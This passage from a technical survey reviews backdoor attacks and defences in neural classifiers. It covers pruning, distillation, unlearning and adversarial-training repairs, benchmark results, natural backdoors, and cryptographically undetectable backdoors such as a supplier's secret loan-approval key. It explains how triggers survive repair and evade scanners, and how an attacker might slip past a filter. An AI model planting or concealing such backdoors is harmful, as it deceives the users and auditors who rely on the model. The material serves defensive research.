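- Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), from 2021, looks for small changes to each unit's weights that cause the most errors on clean images. Units that serve a backdoor tend to be unusually sensitive to such changes, and the method removes them.
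- Neural attention distillation (NAD), also from 2021, fine-tunes a copy of the network to act as a teacher. It then trains the original on clean images to match the teacher's attention maps, which show how strongly each layer responds to each part of the picture.
- I-BAU, from 2022, looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network misclassify many clean images, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger, and trains the network to resist it:

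$$\min_w \max_{\|\delta\| \leq C} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_w(x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

I-BAU resembles adversarial training, but it applies the same perturbation to every image. It also estimates how the worst perturbation would shift as the weights change, which ordinary adversarial training does not do.

All of these need a small set of clean images with correct labels. Huang and colleagues tested NAD and a repair that trains the network to ignore the trigger found by Neural Cleanse, using the same 2,500 CIFAR-10 images (5% of the clean training set) for each. The table compares both with Huang and colleagues' method.

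| Defence | Patch | Blended picture | Warped image | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 94.1% to 94.9% |
| Neural Cleanse with unlearning | 2.3% | 5.7% | 98.5% | 92.4% to 94.3% |
| NAD | 1.2% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 89.7% to 91.8% |
| Decoupled training (no extra clean data) | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 91.2% to 92.4% |

The middle columns give attack success rates. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch, so it had almost no effect on a backdoor that responds to warping. In Li and colleagues' tests of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 20.4% after NAD and 75.1% after fine-pruning. Both sets of results come from researchers with a competing method, although Huang and colleagues tuned NAD separately for each attack and reported its best results.

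Peng and colleagues' repair method, TSC, relies on the fact that reordering a network's units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. It has two stages:

1. Make a reordered copy of the backdoored network that is as different from the original as possible. Train a curve of intermediate networks between the two using only clean images, and take one from near the middle. Mixing mismatched units disrupts both the ordinary task and the backdoor, but the clean images restore only the ordinary task.
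2. Reorder the original to match this intermediate network, train a second curve between them, and take a network from it that has recovered more of the clean accuracy.

The method needs a small set of clean data, which can be unlabelled if the original training used no labels, so it also works on encoders trained by self-supervised learning. Peng and colleagues report results comparable to the best existing methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, including at low poison rates. Their theoretical guarantee is only that the method raises an upper bound on the loss for poisoned images, which doesn't prove that the loss itself rises.

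### Is the backdoor really gone?

The attack success rate measures only how a network responds to the trigger used in the test. A repaired network might still respond to a slightly different trigger, or it might keep most of the backdoor, which further training could reactivate.

An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates the second risk. They used ABL to find and discard suspicious images, then used the remaining data to try several ways of repairing a network with a patch backdoor. After they fine-tuned all the layers, the attack still succeeded 99.1% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the same data had an attack success rate of 11.2%, so the data were probably almost clean and the fine-tuned network had kept its old backdoor. Fine-tuning only the last layers lowered the rate to 22.3%, but the earlier layers were unchanged and should still respond to the trigger.

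That could be enough for the backdoor to return, as with BadEncoder's backdoored feature layers. If someone later adapts the repaired network to a new task, the new final layers might learn to use the trigger's features again, especially if the new data contain a few poisoned images. The experiment did not test this. Any repair could be tested more convincingly by training the network further and then measuring the attack's success rate again, with both the original trigger and altered versions of it.

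Backdoors planted directly in the weights may be even harder to remove. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that such backdoors can survive both fine-tuning and compression of the network.

### How researchers test backdoor defences

Most of the results above come from papers that introduce a defence. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), Abad, Krček and colleagues (November 2025) examined how such papers test their methods. They read 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences.

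Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. The most common test attacks were the patch and the blended picture, both from 2017, and few papers tried clean-label attacks. About 58% of papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences, 55% at AI conferences). Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, and many did not report clean accuracy.

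### What happened in a common test

Abad and colleagues then tested a selection of 16 defences themselves, although parts of the paper give the number as 15. The tests covered three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, with poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. The five attacks were Gu and colleagues' patch, Chen and colleagues' blended picture, WaNet's warping, AdvDoor (whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation) and the clean-label Narcissus. Nearly 2,800 runs succeeded, using more than 170 days of computing time.

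The table shows average results on CIFAR-100 for six defences. PDB plants the defender's own harmless backdoor during training to counter the attacker's. Trap and Replace steers the backdoor into a part of the network that the defender then replaces. Metasift is designed to pick out a clean subset of the training data.

| Defence | Attack success, 1% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned | Clean accuracy, no attack |
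|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 33.2% | 25.0% | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 20.7% | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 17.5% | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 26.2% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 95.3% | 57.9% | 69.1% |
| Metasift | 22.7% | 68.3% | 12.3% | 12.6% |

Abad and colleagues judge NAD the best defence overall on CIFAR-100. With NAD, attacks on the convolutional networks succeeded about 25% of the time, and PDB was close behind. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded only about 74% of the time on average, because the blended and warping attacks often failed. NAD therefore cut the success rate by about two-thirds, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about 12 percentage points, even when there was no attack.

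The average also combines very different results for different triggers. NAD and PDB cut the success of simple triggers to 1% or less, but Narcissus, a clean-label attack, was much harder to stop. AIBD (a defence that borrows from adversarial attacks) and Metasift suppressed it, but only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace offered the most usable compromise, with about 22% attack success and 53% clean accuracy. Narcissus also evaded the three detectors in the study, including Neural Cleanse. NAD and PDB appear to do better at 20% poisoning than at 1%, probably because the 20% results exclude Narcissus. A whole CIFAR-100 class is only 1% of the training set, so the researchers couldn't run a clean-label attack at the higher rate.

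On ImageNet, only Metasift kept the attack success rate low and the network usable. The attack's average success rate was at most 1% for every architecture, though it reached 1.4% at the highest poison rate, and clean accuracy was about 66% to 80%. NAD left clean accuracy at 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. ABL did the same whenever the data were poisoned, and I-BAU did little better. AIBD and PDB have no ImageNet results, and both were among the methods that did not finish within ten hours.

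Metasift's success on ImageNet was only against the three older attacks. AdvDoor and Narcissus almost never worked there even without a defence, so we can't tell from the test whether Metasift would stop a clean-label attack that did work at that scale.

Its opposite results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet also suggest that settings matter a lot. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings throughout and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. Default settings are still a reasonable test, because users don't know which attack to tune for. When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single good run is weak evidence that a defence works.

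None of the five attacks was designed to beat a particular defence, so the results probably make the defences look better than they are. The paper itself criticises others for omitting such adaptive attacks.

BackdoorBench, a 2022 benchmark, compared defences under common conditions, but Abad and colleagues say it covers only 12 methods and a narrow range of threat models. Their newer study varies the poison rate and trigger type more systematically and also measures running time. It did not include TSC, whose own supervised tests used at most 100 ImageNet classes. Many methods failed on the full ImageNet dataset, so TSC's results on smaller datasets are not enough to show that it would work there.

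## Does a defence against one attack help against the other?

In principle, a defence against adversarial examples should also work against backdoors with small triggers. If a trigger changes an image by no more than the budget ε, a triggered image that gets the wrong label is an adversarial example. A classifier with no adversarial examples within that budget therefore has no backdoor with a trigger that small. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state this as an inequality in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*: for triggers within the budget, the share of images on which a backdoor works is at most the share that have an adversarial example.

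In practice, two things limit how well adversarial training protects against backdoors. Many triggers change pixels by more than it is designed to handle, since turning a black pixel white is a change of 255 levels and adversarial training typically covers changes of up to 8. And when the training data are poisoned, adversarial training can make a network respond to the trigger more reliably.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

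Ordinary training also leaves behind trigger-like weaknesses other than universal perturbations. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) study a broader group, which they call natural backdoors. A natural backdoor is any fixed transformation that makes a classifier assign most images to a chosen class without changing how a person would label them. Unlike a universal perturbation, it may be easy to see.

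Researchers searched 56 normally trained image and language models from the internet and found at least one natural backdoor in each, 315 in total. In one ImageNet network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels (0.9% of the image) caused 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to be classified as the same class. The patch for a backdoor that an attacker had planted in another ImageNet network was larger, covering 4.6% of the image.

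Existing scanners found at most 65 natural backdoors in these models. Part of the gap comes from the wider search, which included style changes and distortions of the whole image, and the total depends on how large a change the researchers allowed. They attribute most natural backdoors to the composition of the datasets, and report that retraining removed the kinds they studied while lowering accuracy by less than 2%.

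An attacker who has the weights can use a natural trigger as easily as a planted one, so a user has reason to worry about both. Whether the trigger was natural or planted matters when a scanner such as Neural Cleanse flags a network and the user has to decide whether the supplier was dishonest.

### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

*EX-RAY* (Liu, 2021) compares a suspected trigger with the features that separate the two classes involved. Suppose a small pattern makes the network classify cats as trucks. The trigger is probably natural if the network responds to it with the same internal features that distinguish real trucks from real cats, and probably planted if it uses different ones. This check removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms from the ABS scanner, but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

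Size is another clue to whether a trigger is natural or planted. *TrojanZoo* (2020) reports that a single pixel could act as a universal perturbation on backdoored networks but not on clean ones. Still, the natural patch that Tao and colleagues found was much smaller than the planted one they compared it with, so size is decisive only in extreme cases.

Natural triggers can also behave like planted ones under further training. *BaDExpert* (2023) describes a detector that fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on clean images with wrong labels, which damages the ordinary task but leaves a backdoor mostly intact. This fine-tuning cut the accuracy of a clean CIFAR-10 network from 94.2% to 44.8%, but the network's natural trigger still worked 95.3% of the time. The detector ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one 92.3% of the time, compared with an average of 99.0% in the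 paper's main tests.

An attacker can use an adversarial perturbation as a backdoor trigger. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) tests this with a universal perturbation computed on a clean network. Such a trigger undermines fine-pruning because it can work through units that clean images also activate. It would probably undermine Liu's comparison of features too.

Trying the trigger on a separately trained clean network can help. The Narcissus trigger almost never worked on such a network. But this test requires clean training data, and the suspect data alone may not be enough to identify an attack. If 500 truck photographs have a white square in the corner, you can't tell from the images whether an attacker or a faulty camera put it there. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence has to make assumptions, and that existing defences already do so, explicitly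 or implicitly.

### How adversarial training can help the attacker

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially against PGD. They put a small patch in the corner of 5% of the training examples, all correctly labelled members of the target class. PGD's L∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

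| Dataset | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 15.2% to 88.9% when 1% of the data was poisoned. On MNIST, certified training with interval bounds raised the rate from 36.3% to 92.4%.

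Weng and colleagues propose that adversarially trained networks rely on features that survive small perturbations, such as a bright patch. This fits Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, in which the network relied more on the trigger when adversarial perturbations made the rest of the image harder to recognise. Adversarial training adds such perturbations to every image. But the explanation is incomplete, because a much subtler trigger, which removed only the blue from a small region, also became more effective under adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (from 33.5% to 72.4%).

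The NeurIPS meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) questioned whether "trade-off" was the right description. It suggested the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and so learn triggers more readily when the triggers are consistent with the class.

The paper also reports that two methods for finding poisoned data, spectral signatures and activation clustering, did worse on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones, while Neural Cleanse did better. However, the poisoned training images had false labels for the ordinary networks and correct labels for the adversarially trained ones, so the label type could account for some of the difference.

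### The trigger decides the outcome

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with more triggers and budgets. For a patch trigger, the earlier result still held at an L∞ training budget of 12/255, where the trigger worked 100% of the time. At 16/255 the backdoor almost disappeared, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

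When the backdoor trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image, adversarial perturbations with a budget of 4/255 were enough to cut the attack success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, with a clean accuracy of 87.2%. Random noise that lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount left the success rate at 56.9%, so the perturbations have to be adversarial.

Gao and colleagues also trained networks against spatial perturbations, which move pixels instead of changing their brightness. Moving pixels distorts a patch, and the training reduced the patch attack's success rate to about 3%, with 84.2% accuracy on clean images. It did little against the blended-picture attack, which still succeeded about 80% of the time.

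Because a defender does not know which trigger to expect, the researchers combined both kinds of perturbation. Across seven attacks, the average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, but average clean accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 81.6%. They also tried an adaptive attack, which failed, but this is weak evidence for the defence because the attack had a success rate of at most 48.7% even on networks with ordinary training. In Gao and colleagues' 2023 journal version, spatial training alone failed against patches with false labels when 10% of the data were poisoned.

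*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a 2024 theory paper, sums up the experimental literature by saying that robust models "may become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks". This is true for small patches and L∞ training, but not for most of the whole-image triggers tested here.

### Filtering first, then adversarial training

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, turned the difference between triggers into a defence that needs no clean data:

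1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Attack every training image with a budget of 2/255, and discard those whose label is hard to change. A perturbation this faint cannot hide a white square, so most images with patches go.
3. Train a new network on the remaining images by ordinary adversarial training, with a budget of 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, the second step cut the share of poisoned images from 10% to 0.13% when the trigger was Gu and colleagues' patch. It caught almost none of the images poisoned with a blended picture, but the third step dealt with those.

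| Trigger | Attack success, adversarial training alone | Attack success, filtering first |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues' patch | 100% | 1.3% |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label patch | 100% | 0.6% |
| A different pattern for each image | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| Blended picture | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Warped image | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Average of seven attacks | 59.2% | 3.0% |

The filtered networks kept 47.2% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, about the same as with adversarial training alone. Their accuracy on clean inputs was 82.9%, compared with 88% to 91% for four defences that address only backdoors. None of the seven attacks was designed to beat this defence. An attacker who knew about it might look for a trigger weak enough to pass the filter but strong enough to survive adversarial training.

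Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, present AIBD, which also looks for images that resist attack. It counts the PGD steps needed to change each image's label and treats those that need the most as poisoned. They also found that when a triggered image does change its label, the new label is often the true one, at least 40% of the time for each of the six attacks they tried. A likely reason is that the perturbation has disabled the trigger, so the network classifies the image by the rest of its content. AIBD therefore gives the suspicious images their new labels and keeps them in the training set.

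On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, AIBD cut the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 85.3%. It worked less well at a poison rate of 1%, and its results held up poorly in independent tests by Abad and colleagues. Yin and colleagues found 97% of the images poisoned with a blended trigger, while Zhao and Wressnegger's filter removed almost none. Yin's method of counting steps may be more sensitive than the filter's test at one small budget, or the triggers may have differed in strength.

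### Unlearning shared adversarial examples

Planting a backdoor changes a network's adversarial examples. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, observed that in a backdoored network, adversarial examples behave like images containing the trigger and activate the same internal units. Zhao and Wressnegger add that the wrong labels given to these examples concentrate on the attacker's target class, whereas in a clean network they are spread evenly across classes. Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, in *ABDP*, use this link between the two attacks to detect a backdoor and identify its target.

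Someone repairing a network could therefore train it on its own adversarial examples, with correct labels. Wei and colleagues argue that this removes too much. Suppose a trigger makes the backdoored network answer "truck". The repaired copy still has the backdoor only if it also answers "truck". Adversarial examples that fool only the copy, or fool the two networks in different ways, have nothing to do with the backdoor, and removing them costs accuracy. Their method, SAU, needs a small set of clean images:

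1. Copy the backdoored network and keep the original fixed.
2. For each clean image, use PGD to look for a perturbation that makes both networks give the same wrong label, $\tilde{y}$.
3. Train the copy to classify clean images correctly and to avoid that shared label, by adding the penalty $-\log(1 - p_{\tilde{y}})$. Here $p_{\tilde{y}}$ is the probability the copy gives to $\tilde{y}$ on the perturbed image.
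4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as the copy changes.

If the copy gives the shared label a probability of 90%, the penalty is 2.30. At 10% it is only 0.11.

Given 5% of the training data as clean images, SAU cut a blended trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 6.1%. On Tiny ImageNet it cut the rate from 99.7% to 0.06%, while the older method I-BAU left it at 93.0%. But the repaired Tiny ImageNet network classified only 25.3% of the triggered images correctly, about half its accuracy on clean images. The penalty trains the copy to give a different label from the original, but that label can still be wrong.

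SAU also failed against warping on Tiny ImageNet, although it worked on CIFAR-10. The inequality behind it assumes that the trigger changes no pixel value by more than the budget, which was 51 brightness levels. The warp's largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged 44 levels on CIFAR-10 but 89 on Tiny ImageNet.

### Can a robustness test vouch for a supplier?

The defences above assume that the backdoor leaves some trace. Goldwasser and colleagues consider what follows if it does not. If a training algorithm produced only classifiers with no adversarial examples, and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, every input to the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example. Yet any efficient test would pass that classifier about as often as the robust one.

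For example, a bank might pay a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a key that shows how to change the last few digits of any requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank could attack the classifier for as long as is practical without finding one of these altered amounts, because finding one requires the key.

How far this applies to real networks depends on the construction. The signature-based backdoor can be added to any classifier, but it is undetectable only to tests that query the classifier. A formal verifier also uses the weights, and a valid proof that no change within the budget alters the answer for an input rules out a trigger of that size for that input. So if an honest training algorithm reliably produces networks that a fast verifier can certify, nobody can plant a fully undetectable backdoor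 of that size in them, because the verifier would expose it. A client who distrusts a supplier should therefore ask for proofs as well as high accuracy under attack. For now, such proofs would cover fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget of 8/255.

### Attacks at several stages

Wu, Zhu and colleagues argue in their 2026 survey that isolated defences cannot stop an attacker who acts at several stages of a model's life. The experiments support part of this. Patch backdoors still worked almost every time after adversarial training alone, and the training made clean-label patch attacks easier. A defender who measured only robust accuracy would have missed this. Researchers have also built an attack that makes a model misbehave only when an input has both a trigger and an adversarial perturbation, and it got past defences aimed at either one alone.

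There is less evidence that an attacker who combines stages would defeat several defences used together. Zhao and Wressnegger's method is little more than a filter followed by standard adversarial training, and it handled both threats in their tests. But they tested the two threats separately, used known attacks, and did not include an attacker who also edits the stored weights after training.
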